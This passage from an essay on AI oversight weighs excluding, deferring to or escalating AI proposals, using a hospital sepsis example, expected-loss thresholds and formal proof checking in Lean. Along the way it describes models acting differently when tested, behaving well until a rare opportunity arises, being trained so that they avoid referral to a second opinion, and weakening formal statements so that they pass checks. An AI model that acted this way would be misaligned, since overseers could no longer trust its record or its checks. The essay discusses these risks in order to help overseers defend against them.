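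These exceptions help the manager choose which proposals to override. The last one is the easiest to abuse, because a manager who dislikes a proposal can nearly always think of something the system might have missed. Overriding the system each time would bring the result back to the 840 in the arithmetic above. A manager would have a stronger case for overriding if they knew that the laboratory had recalibrated its blood test halfway through the period and that the system's records did not mention it. Lange suggests that the user can tell the system such a fact and ask for a new assessment. That is sensible, although a system that tends to agree with its users may change its answer to match the user's view, whether or not the fact justifies the change.

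Lange expects few current systems to meet the conditions for this kind of deference. Some narrow medical-imaging systems come close, because they have been through rigorous clinical validation and give clinicians a way to question odd results.

### Whether an old record covers a new case

The calculations so far took the AI's 90% as given. An overseer has to estimate that figure from past cases and assume it holds for the next one.

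Thirty-eight out of forty is 95%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 83% to 99%. Even that range assumes that the forty-first proposal resembles the others. If thirty-six of the forty were about staffing and beds, only four are relevant to a change of antibiotic, and four successes out of four are compatible with a true rate just under 50%. Lange's exception for questions outside the validated domain would cover this case only if someone has written down what that domain is.

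Overseers need a longer record when the stakes are higher, because the worst errors are usually rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than one proposal in a thousand would cause a disaster, the hospital would need about 3,000 proposals in a row without a disaster. A success rate also counts harmless and fatal errors the same.

A proven record may belong to an earlier system, because a supplier can replace the model behind a product and keep the product's name. Goldman allowed novices to infer that people trained by proven experts are probably competent too, but a new model can be better than its predecessor on average and worse at a particular task. The hospital can rerun the forty old cases on the new model fairly easily. However, if the new model's training data includes the results, the model may simply reproduce them.

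The most awkward possibility is that a system behaves differently during tests. It can do this without scheming, as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did when it recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only until the test ended. AI researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*, and people who tested leading models in 2026 reported signs of it.

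Such signs do not prove that a model behaves worse in ordinary use. A system that gets thirty-eight difficult proposals right can evidently do the work, because it cannot fake an ability it lacks. But it may take less care, and be less honest about gaps in the data, when it does not expect anyone to check. Evaluation awareness therefore weakens a record of good conduct more than a record of correct answers.

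A record that dealt with all these doubts would have to contain much more than a success rate:

- the exact model version, instructions and data behind each result
- every proposal the system made, sorted by kind of question, including any that staff dropped
- proof that someone logged each proposal before anyone knew the outcome
- the severity of each error, and how the existing procedure did on comparable cases
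- the cases in which staff overrode the system, and who turned out to be right, where anyone could establish it
- results from ordinary use alongside results from tests

The hospital could safely collect results from ordinary use by recording the system's advice on real patients for six months, without acting on it, and scoring it afterwards. If the system did as well as it had in tests, evaluation awareness would be an unlikely explanation for its good test scores, provided that nothing in the cases revealed to the system that it was being tested.

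Even this would not rule out a system that behaves well until a rare opportunity arises, because a record without such opportunities gives no evidence of how the system would act in one. For the sepsis protocol, this risk is remote compared with ordinary statistical error. A developer's review board faces it directly when deciding whether to accept an AI's safety analysis of a powerful new model, so a good record on routine work is a poor reason to defer in that case.

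## The case for escalating, and who or what can receive the question

When a system's record does not cover the decision, the overseer can still look for someone or something able to check the reasoning. The argument for doing so starts from the fact that an overseer's failure to follow the reasoning is weak evidence about whether it is correct. Without statistical training, the hospital manager would get lost in forty pages of statistics whether or not they were correct, so getting lost provides almost no evidence about the antibiotic.

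Suppose again that 30% of the system's proposals are sound. If the manager fails to follow 99% of sound analyses and all unsound ones, the manager's failure to follow this one leaves the chance that it is sound at almost exactly 30%. A medical statistician might fail to follow only 5% of sound analyses but half of the unsound ones. If the statistician cannot follow this one, the chance that it is sound falls to about 4%. These percentages are invented, but readers do differ in this way. An overseer who excludes or defers never finds out whether a competent reader could have followed the analysis.

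### Asking an expert, or a whole field

A statistician can check whether the adjustment for sicker patients suits the data and whether the calculations support the proposal, but may not know that the wards stopped using one of the drugs for a month because of a shortage. Experts can also be careless or biased, and the manager would struggle to notice.

Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, proposed that US courts rely on fields instead of individual experts. Cheng, a law professor with a doctorate in statistics, starts from Brewer's problem that jurors must choose between experts in a subject they do not know. Under the proposal, jurors would decide whether the scientific community believes that drug A causes disease X, instead of deciding for themselves whether it does. If the community believes it, the jury would have to treat it as a fact.

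Under this rule the two sides would still bring their own witnesses, but the witnesses would testify about what experts in their field believe. Jurors could also use official consensus statements and systematic reviews. They would defer to scientists only on factual questions, such as whether a chemical causes cancer, and would still decide whether the manufacturer was negligent.

Cheng's rule is weakest when a new idea is right. For years, doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005. Cheng accepts that his rule would have gone against them, but he thinks laypeople have little chance of identifying the rare maverick who is right. He also opposes an exception for consensus views that look obviously wrong. In studies of statistical prediction, accuracy fell when clinicians could exempt cases they considered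 special.

This conservatism matters more for AI, because overseers often want an AI system for results that no field has reached yet. No scientific community has a view on a proposal that a hospital's system produced last week about the hospital's own patients. Cheng discusses a similar problem with facts specific to one case, such as the cause of a particular car crash. One of his solutions is to ask which method the community accepts and then rely on an expert who applies it. The manager could ask whether medical statisticians accept this way of adjusting for sicker patients, and hire one to check that the system did it correctly. That would expose a bad method or a calculation error, though an accepted method can still give a wrong answer if the patient records are poor.

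Cheng assumes that a layperson can find out what a field believes without any expertise. Evans (2022) disputes this in *The Consensus Rule*, a reply that shares Cheng's title. Experts who agree that two things are correlated may disagree that one causes the other, so the degree of consensus depends on how the claim is worded. It also depends on whom the court asks. Fingerprint examiners would vouch for fingerprint identification, while a more critical group of academics would say that nobody has established its reliability. An overseer who asked whether experts trust a kind of AI system would similarly have to choose between asking the people who build such systems and the people who test them. Evans, a sociologist, predicts that lawyers would argue about what scientists believe instead of about the science, and that jurors would again rely on everyday cues about whom to trust.

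Evans is probably right about contested questions. On settled ones, a published guideline is much easier to find and understand than the research behind it, and Cheng's rule would work fairly well.

Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, would have judges hold a hearing on scientific consensus before the trial. Judges meet many experts over a career and can get better at telling who speaks for a field. The lawyer Nathan Schachtman asked whether a court should consult cardiologists or epidemiologists about a drug's possible link to heart attacks, and what it should do if the consensus rests on one trial with suspect data. They reply that a party must be able to challenge a finding of consensus. That is sensible, but if the challenge is about suspect data, the judge has to evaluate the science, which the proposal was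 meant to avoid.

When a field is split, Cheng would let the jury decide, preferably by choosing between established schools of thought rather than inventing its own theory. He doubts that a court can do much better than a coin flip then. Caudill and colleagues would keep the judge's current gatekeeping as a fallback, so that jurors at least do not hear fringe views. Neither proposal resolves the disagreement. A manager who learns that statisticians are divided over the sepsis analysis knows more than before, but still has to decide whether to adopt the new antibiotic.

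### Sending only the doubtful cases

Experts are too few to check everything, so an overseer may want to send them only the cases in which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) tested a simple way of choosing these cases in *Fail Fast, or Ask*. Reasoning models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them, so the researchers sent the longest responses to a human expert.

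The researchers used 500 of the hardest problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Qwen3 235B, an open Chinese model, got 2.8% of them wrong. When the researchers removed the 7.5% of problems with the longest responses, the error rate on the rest fell below 1%. The error rate of DeepSeek R1, another open model, fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it handed over 20% of the problems, and most of that gain came from the first 7.5%.

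The selection worked well for Qwen3. The model got about 14 of 500 problems wrong. Fewer than 5 of those errors can have been among the roughly 462 problems it kept, so at least 9 were among the 38 it handed over. The expert would therefore have received a batch in which about a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, compared with less than 3% overall.

No expert took part, however. Zellinger and Thomson assumed a human who answers every question instantly and correctly. They point out that people may struggle with the same problems as the model, which they call *accuracy drag*. On the figures above, an expert who got a quarter of the difficult batch wrong would remove roughly as many errors as they introduced. A hospital should therefore choose its statistician for skill with difficult analyses, since those are the ones the statistician will receive.

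The method did not help with OpenAI's o3. The model got 3.8% of the problems wrong, but its longest responses were not reliably its worst. It also wrote only about 2,200 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with roughly 10,000 for the other two models. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI had optimised o3's thinking in ways that weakened the link between length and difficulty.

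Their explanation is tentative, but there is a general reason to expect the problem. A model's long responses contain more errors because it tends to write more about hard problems, but making it think for longer usually improves its answers. If a developer penalises long responses in training to save money, the model will write less about hard problems without getting better at them, and the overseer will no longer be able to use length as a warning sign.

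Training can also make a model less likely to trigger a referral when one is needed. If a developer rewards a model when users accept its answers without a second opinion, training reinforces anything that prevents a referral, including short, confident working on problems the model cannot solve. This can happen without any intention to deceive. The same risk applies to a confidence score, or any other signal that the model produces and training can change. An overseer can guard against it by also sending the expert a random sample of the cases that raised no alarm. The model cannot influence which of these cases are sampled, and the errors among them show whether the signal still works.

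A separate model could supply the signal. In a second set-up, Zellinger and Thomson put a faster model in front of the reasoning model. The faster model estimated the chance that its own answer was right, then answered, passed the question to the reasoning model or sent it straight to the expert. When the faster model handled 60% of the questions without the reasoning model, the system with DeepSeek R1 took about 37% less time and cost about 46% less. But its average accuracy on the questions it didn't send to the expert fell from 96% to 91%, so its error rate more than doubled.

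Overseers can also try to learn for themselves where a system goes wrong. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022), online workers saw selected examples of a simulated AI's successes and failures at answering questions about short texts, and wrote down a rule after each one. Only about half of the workers identified where the AI made mistakes. Those who did went on to perform better. Such training seems worthwhile, but a hospital could not rely on it alone to decide which proposals a statistician sees.

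### Accepting a proof without following it

Mathematicians can send a proof to a program instead of a person. Lean, the best known proof checker, works on proofs written in its own formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually has to do the checking because there are so many steps.

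The process runs as follows:

1. A person or an AI writes the theorem as a formal statement, for example that no rational number *q* satisfies *q* × *q* = 2.
2. They write the proof as code, in which each step uses the axioms, earlier theorems or previous steps.
3. A fairly small program called the *kernel* checks every step against the rules of logic.
4. If any step breaks a rule, Lean rejects the proof. If none does, the statement follows from the axioms.

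A reader who understands the statement about *q* can now accept it without looking at the proof. It makes no difference whether a professor or an AI wrote the code, how long it is, or whether anyone finds it illuminating.

Mathematicians used this form of escalation on their own work before AI could write such proofs. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to check whether a proof was correct. A team of volunteers finished translating it into Lean in July 2022. AI systems have since made the translation much faster. Hales's list of formalised theorems now includes Fermat's Last Theorem and the result that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force.

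On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. The company says its models worked for an average of three hours on each result, as reported in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A specialist who needed one week per paper would take about fourteen years to check them all. Around 45% of the papers came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel would catch.

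A reader who accepts a theorem because Lean has checked it, without following the proof, is trusting a program, which may look like deference. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the *Proofs and Prompts* article, says he believes such theorems, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. However, the program is much simpler than the AI that wrote the proof, it does one narrow job, and anyone with a computer can run it again. Lean has had a bug that undermined its guarantee, as Xena notes, and may have others. Running the proof through several independently written kernels reduces that risk, because a bad step would get through only if every kernel had a fault that allowed it.

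### What people still have to read

No kernel can check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with a fake version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the two primes add up to the target with a subtraction of this kind. The primes 3 and 3 then satisfied the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernels he used correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement was true even though it was not Goldbach's conjecture.

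Karazoupis built the fault deliberately, but a translator can introduce one by accident, and an AI that is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its code has an incentive to make the statement easier to prove. Xena therefore advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before trusting it. In November 2026, Xena reported that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's 722 papers.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not correspond to the version in ordinary mathematical language. This does not cast doubt on the theorem, which needs only a correct formal statement and a proof that Lean accepts, but it means that Lean has not checked the argument mathematicians will read and learn from. The paper also proves that no algorithm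 can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case, though people can still check a particular statement with care.

The clearest example of such a check concerns quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, a proof that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, and Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that it would have to wait while the committee dealt with the Lean version. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a series of statements by the committee, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November that they were checking whether the Lean version's definitions and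 claims matched the standard ones. They did not need to follow every step of the proof to do this.

The committee found that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. It wrote stronger tests and accepted the result after the proof passed them. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. A kernel could not have found either problem. The certificate let five specialists concentrate on what the theorem said and where its ideas came from, but the task still required their expertise.

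### Why most questions have no certificate

The hospital manager cannot send the sepsis proposal to Lean. A program could confirm that the forty pages contain no arithmetic mistakes, or even prove that the new antibiotic is better if certain assumptions hold. Those assumptions would include that the records are accurate and that they list every reason doctors had for choosing one drug over another. These are claims about what happened on the wards, and they cannot be proved from axioms. The nearest thing to a certificate would be a trial, which takes months and puts patients at some risk.

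Some practical questions have answers that are easy to check. Anyone can verify that a staff timetable gives no nurse two shifts at once, however the AI arrived at it. But to write a formal test, someone must say exactly what counts as success, and most decisions involve a goal that nobody has fully written down. A timetable with no double bookings can still leave the least experienced nurses alone at night.

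Ethical questions are harder to escalate. Suppose the new antibiotic saves more lives this year but speeds up the spread of resistant bacteria, which will kill other people later. A proof can show what follows from a given weighting of those deaths, but people have to choose the weighting. Expert consensus cannot settle that choice either, and Cheng explicitly leaves value judgements out of his rule. The hospital could refer the question to an ethics committee, which might be fairer than the manager and might make the decision easier for patients to accept. But the committee would be choosing a weighting, not checking an answer.

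### Where escalation ends

Whoever receives the question becomes an overseer. The statistician may find that the forty pages use a method from another specialty and send them to a colleague, who may have the same trouble. Escalating can settle the question if it reaches someone who follows the reasoning, or a mechanical check that covers the claim. Otherwise the last person to receive it has to exclude or defer, as the manager would have done without escalating.

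Escalation can do harm if it hides the fact that nobody checked the analysis. If a professor approves the analysis because the system has a good record, the manager will probably believe that an expert has checked it, when both of them have deferred to the system. The manager should therefore ask the professor which parts they checked, which they took on trust, and what they would have expected to see if the analysis were wrong.

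As AI systems improve, more of their work will be beyond any available expert, and escalation chains that end with a person will fail more often. Mechanical checks avoid this problem because a proof checker's kernel can check a proof that no human understands. For questions without a machine-checkable certificate, some researchers hope to use debate.

The scarcity of qualified reviewers is a more immediate problem. If the system produced a proposal like this one every day, the hospital would need more than one full-time statistician to read them. It can reduce the load by sending only the doubtful cases, as some breast-screening trials have done with mammograms. Whether the remaining cases are worth the statisticians' time depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

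Reviewers who see every proposal may also become less attentive. If 3% of the proposals are faulty, the statistician will on average see more than thirty good ones for each bad one, and after a few months may approve them with little scrutiny. The manager may also become less careful, assuming that the statistician will catch any mistakes. Selecting doubtful cases helps here too, because a reviewer who finds a fault in every fourth file has a reason to keep reading closely. The hospital could also slip in a few old analyses with known errors and count how many the statistician catches. This would give it a track record for the reviewer, which most organisations never collect.

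### While the answer is pending

An overseer who escalates must also decide what happens in the meantime. The patients who arrive tonight need an antibiotic, whatever the statistician decides next month. Cheng quotes an expert from breast implant litigation who argued that a scientist can report that the data are insufficient, but a doctor who does nothing has still chosen a course of action.

The Yang–Mills committee faced the same kind of decision and was criticised for withholding OpenAI's material during its review. Douglas and colleagues still think a short hold of fixed length is worthwhile, because a result can then appear with an account of what it establishes. But they did not think the group applying such a policy should also set it. On 25 November they released everything else they had, marked as unassessed and with a list of the problems they knew about. This suits mathematics,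 where an unchecked proof on a website harms hardly anyone and other experts can start reading it. A hospital could likewise circulate its forty pages to other hospitals, but it could not put an unassessed protocol into use and leave the doctors to judge it.

Before sending the question, the manager should set a deadline and decide what to do while waiting and what to do if no answer comes. Both decisions depend on how well the old protocol works and how good the system's record is on similar changes. If these favour the new antibiotic, the manager might introduce it on one ward until a set date, after which the change lapses unless someone renews it. The same considerations apply if the deadline passes without an answer or the experts disagree. But if a competent statistician reads the analysis and cannot make sense of it, that is evidence against the proposal.

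Without a deadline, escalation can exclude a proposal without anyone having to defend the decision, because the proposal stays "under review". If a developer instead releases a model while outside testers are still working and treats their silence as approval, it has deferred to its own safety analysis. People may already be relying on the model by the time the testers report.

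## Which mistake costs more

An overseer choosing a default must weigh the mistake of acting on a wrong output against that of refusing a right one. The arguments for excluding, deferring and escalating differ first in their assumptions about how likely and how harmful each mistake is.

Let *q* be the probability that the output is right, *A* the loss from a false acceptance and *R* the loss from a false rejection. Both losses measure how much worse things turn out than if the overseer had chosen correctly, so a correct choice costs nothing. The expected losses are:

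deferring: (1 − q)A

excluding: qR

Deferring is better when (1 − q)A is less than qR, which rearranges to

q > A/(A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half. Suppose the hospital manager thinks adopting a bad sepsis protocol would be ten times as bad as refusing a good one, so that *A* = 10 and *R* = 1. The manager should then prefer deferring to excluding only if *q* is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

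Escalating has a cost of its own, *e*, which covers the statistician's fee and the staff's time. If the check is perfect and the manager acts on the verdict, the loss is *e* whatever the value of *q*. Escalating therefore beats excluding when *e* is less than qR, and beats deferring when *e* is less than (1 − q)A. It is the best of the three when

e/R < q < 1 − e/A.

With *e* = 0.3, this middle band runs from 0.3 to 0.97.

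| Probability that the proposal is right | Loss from excluding | Loss from deferring | Loss from escalating | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 8.00 | 0.30 | Exclude |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.30 | Escalate |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Escalate |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Defer |

Thirty-eight successes in forty gives 0.95, so on these numbers the manager should still ask the statistician. If *e* reaches AR/(A + R), here about 0.91, the band disappears and the manager must choose between excluding and deferring.

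The rule comes from engineering. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. For two classes, if a misclassification costs 1 and declining costs *c*, the system should decline whenever the probability of each class lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. Setting *A* = *R* = 1 and *e* = *c* in the formula above gives the same band. Engineers call declining "rejection", but here it corresponds to escalating, since a human expert can take over the case (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021). Pauker and Kassirer described a medical version in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in which a doctor withholds treatment below one probability of disease, treats above a higher one, and orders a test in between.

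### When the check is imperfect or slow

Few checks outside formal mathematics come close to perfect. Let *s* be the share of right outputs that a check passes and *f* the share of wrong ones that it passes. The loss from escalating becomes e + q(1 − s)R + (1 − q)fA, and the band narrows to

(e + fA)/(sR + fA) < q < ((1 − f)A − e)/((1 − f)A + (1 − s)R).

When *e* is zero, these limits match the formulas for diagnostic tests in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023). If the statistician passes 95% of sound analyses and 10% of unsound ones, the band runs from 0.67 to 0.96. The band narrows mostly at the lower end, because even a fairly careful reviewer lets through some serious mistakes when many proposals are wrong.

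Cheaper reviewers may be much worse. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on a language model's answers to MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. On average, a judge accepted 93% of the right answers and 51% of the wrong ones. With those error rates and the hospital's losses, escalation would be worthwhile only when the probability that the AI is right is between 0.89 and 0.93. Even if the judge were free, the range would be only 0.84 to 0.99.

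Asking more judges did not help with these problems. A majority vote over nine calls accepted slightly more of the wrong answers, 53%, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. But on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, so an overseer has to check whether extra opinions help with the kind of question at hand.

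A slow check also narrows the band, because the old protocol stays in force while the statistician reads. If a three-month wait loses a quarter of a sound proposal's benefit, a perfect check is worthwhile only from 0.40 to about 0.946. The manager's 0.95 is just above the band, so deferring is slightly better than waiting for the check.

### How likely the output is to be right

The natural starting point for *q* is the base rate, the share of similar outputs that turned out to be right. The base rate can mislead if those outputs aren't similar enough. In data that Iyengar reanalysed, a small Llama model solved the average MATH problem 27% of the time, but it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems, so 27% would be far too high an estimate for any of those 44.

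The overseer's confusion can then change *q*. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the output is right by P(confused | right) / P(confused | wrong). For the manager, who gets lost in almost every analysis, this ratio is close to one and *q* barely changes. For the statistician in the earlier example, it is one tenth. A *q* of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1. If the statistician gets lost, the odds fall to 1.9 to 1 and *q* falls to about 0.66.

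That is too low for deferring but well within the range that justifies a perfect check, so a sufficiently reliable second reader would be worth consulting. If another equally good statistician can't follow the reasoning either, for unrelated reasons, *q* falls to about 0.16 and the manager should exclude the proposal. If both fail because the method comes from a specialty that neither knows, the second failure lowers *q* very little further.

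There is little direct evidence that wrong work is harder to read. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, collected short programs that language models had written and that passed a standard set of tests. Those that failed a more thorough set tended to follow guidelines on naming, comments and length less well than the correct ones, and the pattern held across the models. This favours treating confusion as a warning, but the researchers scored style mechanically and did not measure whether readers were confused. The length of a model's working can be a stronger sign of error. In the Qwen3 figures given earlier, very long responses were roughly ten times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, though length was little use with o3.

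Selection can lower *q* without the overseer noticing. An output that passes a useful check is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. But if the system keeps trying until something passes, the outputs that reach the overseer will be wrong more often than outputs that pass on the first attempt.

Suppose a system works on 100 questions and always gets 70 of them right. On each attempt at the other 30, it has a 5% chance of giving a right answer that passes and a 19% chance of giving a wrong answer that passes. After one attempt each, about 77 answers have passed, and 93% of them are right. If the system retries until every question has a passing answer, only 76% are right. With the hospital's losses, deferring is better than excluding when the system makes one attempt per question, but worse when it retries until every question has a passing answer. The manager would see the same approval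 in both cases, and so needs to know how many attempts the system made.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real programs. The easy tasks passed within a few attempts, and retries on the remaining hard ones produced a growing share of faulty programs. When a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free.

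Iyengar found that when a stronger model writes a wrong program, that program is more likely to pass a fixed set of tests. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A hospital that measured its checks on last year's model may be underestimating the share of this year's mistakes that will get past them. Even so, the programs that passed were more often wrong when they came from weaker models.

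### How much each mistake costs

The values of *A* and *R* depend on what the overseer does instead of deferring. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 sepsis patients die under the old protocol, and that the new one would bring this to 195 if the analysis is right and 250 if it is wrong. A false rejection then causes 5 extra deaths and a false acceptance 50, the ten-to-one ratio used so far. If bacteria become resistant to the old antibiotic and deaths under it rise to 220, the extra deaths become 25 and 30. With the same AI, the threshold for deferring drops from 0.91 to 0.55.

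In a yes-or-no decision, overriding the AI means choosing the opposite answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) analysed such decisions in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If an AI is right 70% of the time and a person overrides 30% of its answers at random, accuracy falls to 58%. They prove that random overrides never raise expected accuracy when the AI does better than chance.

Urgency raises *R*. In one of the studies that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, clinicians decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. Their choices implied treating stable inpatients only when the probability of tuberculosis was above 79.6%, but treating unstable inpatients when it was above 3.4%, because leaving a very sick patient untreated is much more dangerous. Toxic treatments raise *A* instead. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine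 through intuitive weighing* gives the example of chemotherapy, where doctors want to be nearly certain before they start.

*A* is smaller if the hospital can reverse a bad decision quickly, but someone has to notice the harm first. A ward with forty sepsis patients a month would expect ten deaths under the faulty protocol instead of eight, a difference no one could tell from chance. A one-month trial on one ward would have the advantage of exposing few patients, but it would probably not reveal the mistake.

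Checking a proposal becomes more worthwhile when many hospitals adopt it. If a hundred hospitals do so, *A* and *R* both become a hundred times as large, so the threshold between excluding and deferring stays at 10/11, but the statistician still needs to read the analysis only once. With *A* = 1,000, *R* = 100 and *e* = 0.3, a perfect check is worthwhile for any *q* between 0.003 and 0.9997. Hospitals that share a system should therefore nearly always share the cost of a proper review. They also have a reason to stagger changes, because if they all switch on the same day, no hospital is left on the old protocol for comparison.

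So far, *A* and *R* have stood for everyone's losses, but the person deciding may not feel both equally. Suppose the manager would get the blame for a harmful new protocol but very little for refusing an improvement, so that *R* feels like 0.1 instead of 1. The manager's private threshold for deferring rises to 0.99, and paying 0.3 for a statistician never seems worthwhile. The manager is then more comfortable excluding, even when that is worse for patients. A supplier that earns a fee for each adopted proposal has the opposite bias.

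Doctors' decisions about tuberculosis may show a bias like the manager's. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations from benefits and harms put the treatment threshold for one form of the disease at around 2–3%, but most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. Clinicians may count a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Or they may consider pressures on their clinics that the calculation leaves out, in which case some of the gap is not a mistake. It is therefore better for an overseer to write down *A* and *R* and let the people affected dispute them than to rely on a feeling about the right threshold.

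### A trial, a screening programme and a model release

William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer is the traditional view of the losses in a criminal trial. Taken literally, it gives a threshold of 10/11 for convicting, the same as the manager's. It does not give a single threshold for AI evidence, because an innocent person may be convicted if the court wrongly accepts an output the prosecution relies on or wrongly refuses one the defence relies on. The second risk is a reason to require less certainty when the defence relies on the output.

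In breast screening, the threshold for deferring to the AI depends on what it reports. Suppose that missing a cancer is twenty times as bad as recalling a healthy woman for more tests. If the AI flags a mammogram, wrongly accepting its report leads only to a needless recall, so deferring is better than excluding when the chance of cancer is above 1/21, or just under 5%. If it clears the mammogram, wrongly accepting its report means missing a cancer, so deferring is better only when the chance that the woman doesn't have cancer is above 20/21, or just over 95%.

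But a system that cleared everybody would easily pass that second test, because if six women in a thousand have cancer, it would be right 99.4% of the time. The programme should therefore also compare deferring to the system with having a radiologist read the mammogram, which is cheap. If the radiologist's reading is always right and costs a hundredth as much as a needless recall, it is worthwhile unless the system has more than a 99.95% chance of being right about that mammogram.

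Releasing a powerful model has a high *A* and a moderate *R*. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who had no say in the decision, while a developer that waits can usually release the model later. With *A* = 1,000 and *R* = 1, the board should not act on an AI's unchecked safety analysis unless *q* is above 0.999. At *q* = 0.99, a perfect outside review would be worth up to 0.99, almost the whole benefit of the release. The form of release also matters, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall one that others have downloaded.

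### When the numbers are missing or one loss is catastrophic

An overseer can often use the calculation without a precise *q*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, a system can answer whenever the probability of one class is above 0.8, without determining whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, a manager who knows only that *q* is between 0.5 and 0.95 should escalate if the check is nearly perfect.

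A case unlike anything in the record is a harder problem. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity*, where a model cannot tell the possible answers apart even though the case resembles its training data, from *novelty*, where the case differs greatly from that data. Many models can report low confidence in an ambiguous case but cannot detect a new one. If a new strain of bacteria reaches the hospital, the system may report the same confidence as before, but its thirty-eight successes no longer provide a usable *q*.

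An overseer can ignore *q* and choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. For the manager, that loss is 10 for deferring, 1 for excluding and 0.3 for escalating to a perfect check, so escalating is the best choice under this rule. With the AI judge described above, the loss from escalating could exceed 5 if the proposal is wrong, so excluding is the best choice.

The case for this caution is strongest when a mistake could be catastrophic. Ordinary losses even out over many decisions, but an organisation cannot recover from a disaster that leaves it unable to make more decisions. Probability estimates are also least reliable for such disasters. An analysis may put the chance of disaster at one in a million, but if one in a thousand such analyses contains a serious error, the reader cannot be nearly that confident. As *A* grows, the threshold A/(A + R) approaches 1, until no realistic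 record can meet it.

One objection to a worst-case rule is that it forbids nearly everything. Almost any decision, including doing nothing, could conceivably lead to catastrophe. The old antibiotic might breed an untreatable strain, and an older AI model kept in service might have a flaw that the new one lacks. If every option has a catastrophic worst case, the rule gives no way to choose between them, and people will tend to apply it only to the option they already dislike.

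This reply defeats the rule as a general default, but worst-case reasoning is still reasonable when someone can describe a specific route to an irreversible disaster, there is some evidence for it, and the alternative has no comparable danger. Releasing downloadable weights for a model that can demonstrably break into well-defended networks could meet these conditions. The sepsis protocol does not, because both options put patients at risk and the manager has to compare how many each endangers.

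### What to measure

Besides keeping the record of proposals and overrides described earlier, a hospital could replace most of the invented numbers by measuring:

- how many attempts the system made before submitting each proposal
- deaths and complications under the old protocol, and under earlier changes that failed
- how long a harmful change stayed in force before anyone noticed
- how often the reviewer passes sound and unsound analyses, how often the reviewer gets lost in each kind, and how long the review takes

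Overall accuracy is not enough to judge the staff's contribution. Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can rise either because people have learned to spot the AI's mistakes or because they have stopped overriding it.

The hospital should first estimate whichever number could change its decision. At *q* = 0.95, deferring has an expected loss of 0.5. If the statistician passes 95% of sound analyses, escalating has a lower expected loss only if the statistician passes fewer than about 30% of unsound ones. The hospital can estimate that rate from a few dozen planted analyses before it sends the forty pages.

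## What each rule rewards in developers and models

The calculations above treat *q*, the probability that an output is right, as fixed. But developers and models adapt to whatever gets their outputs accepted, so an overseer's default rule can change *q*. Supporters of exclusion hope that refusing unexplained work will lead to better explanations, while critics expect it to make explanations more convincing without necessarily making them better.

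### When silence counts against the seller

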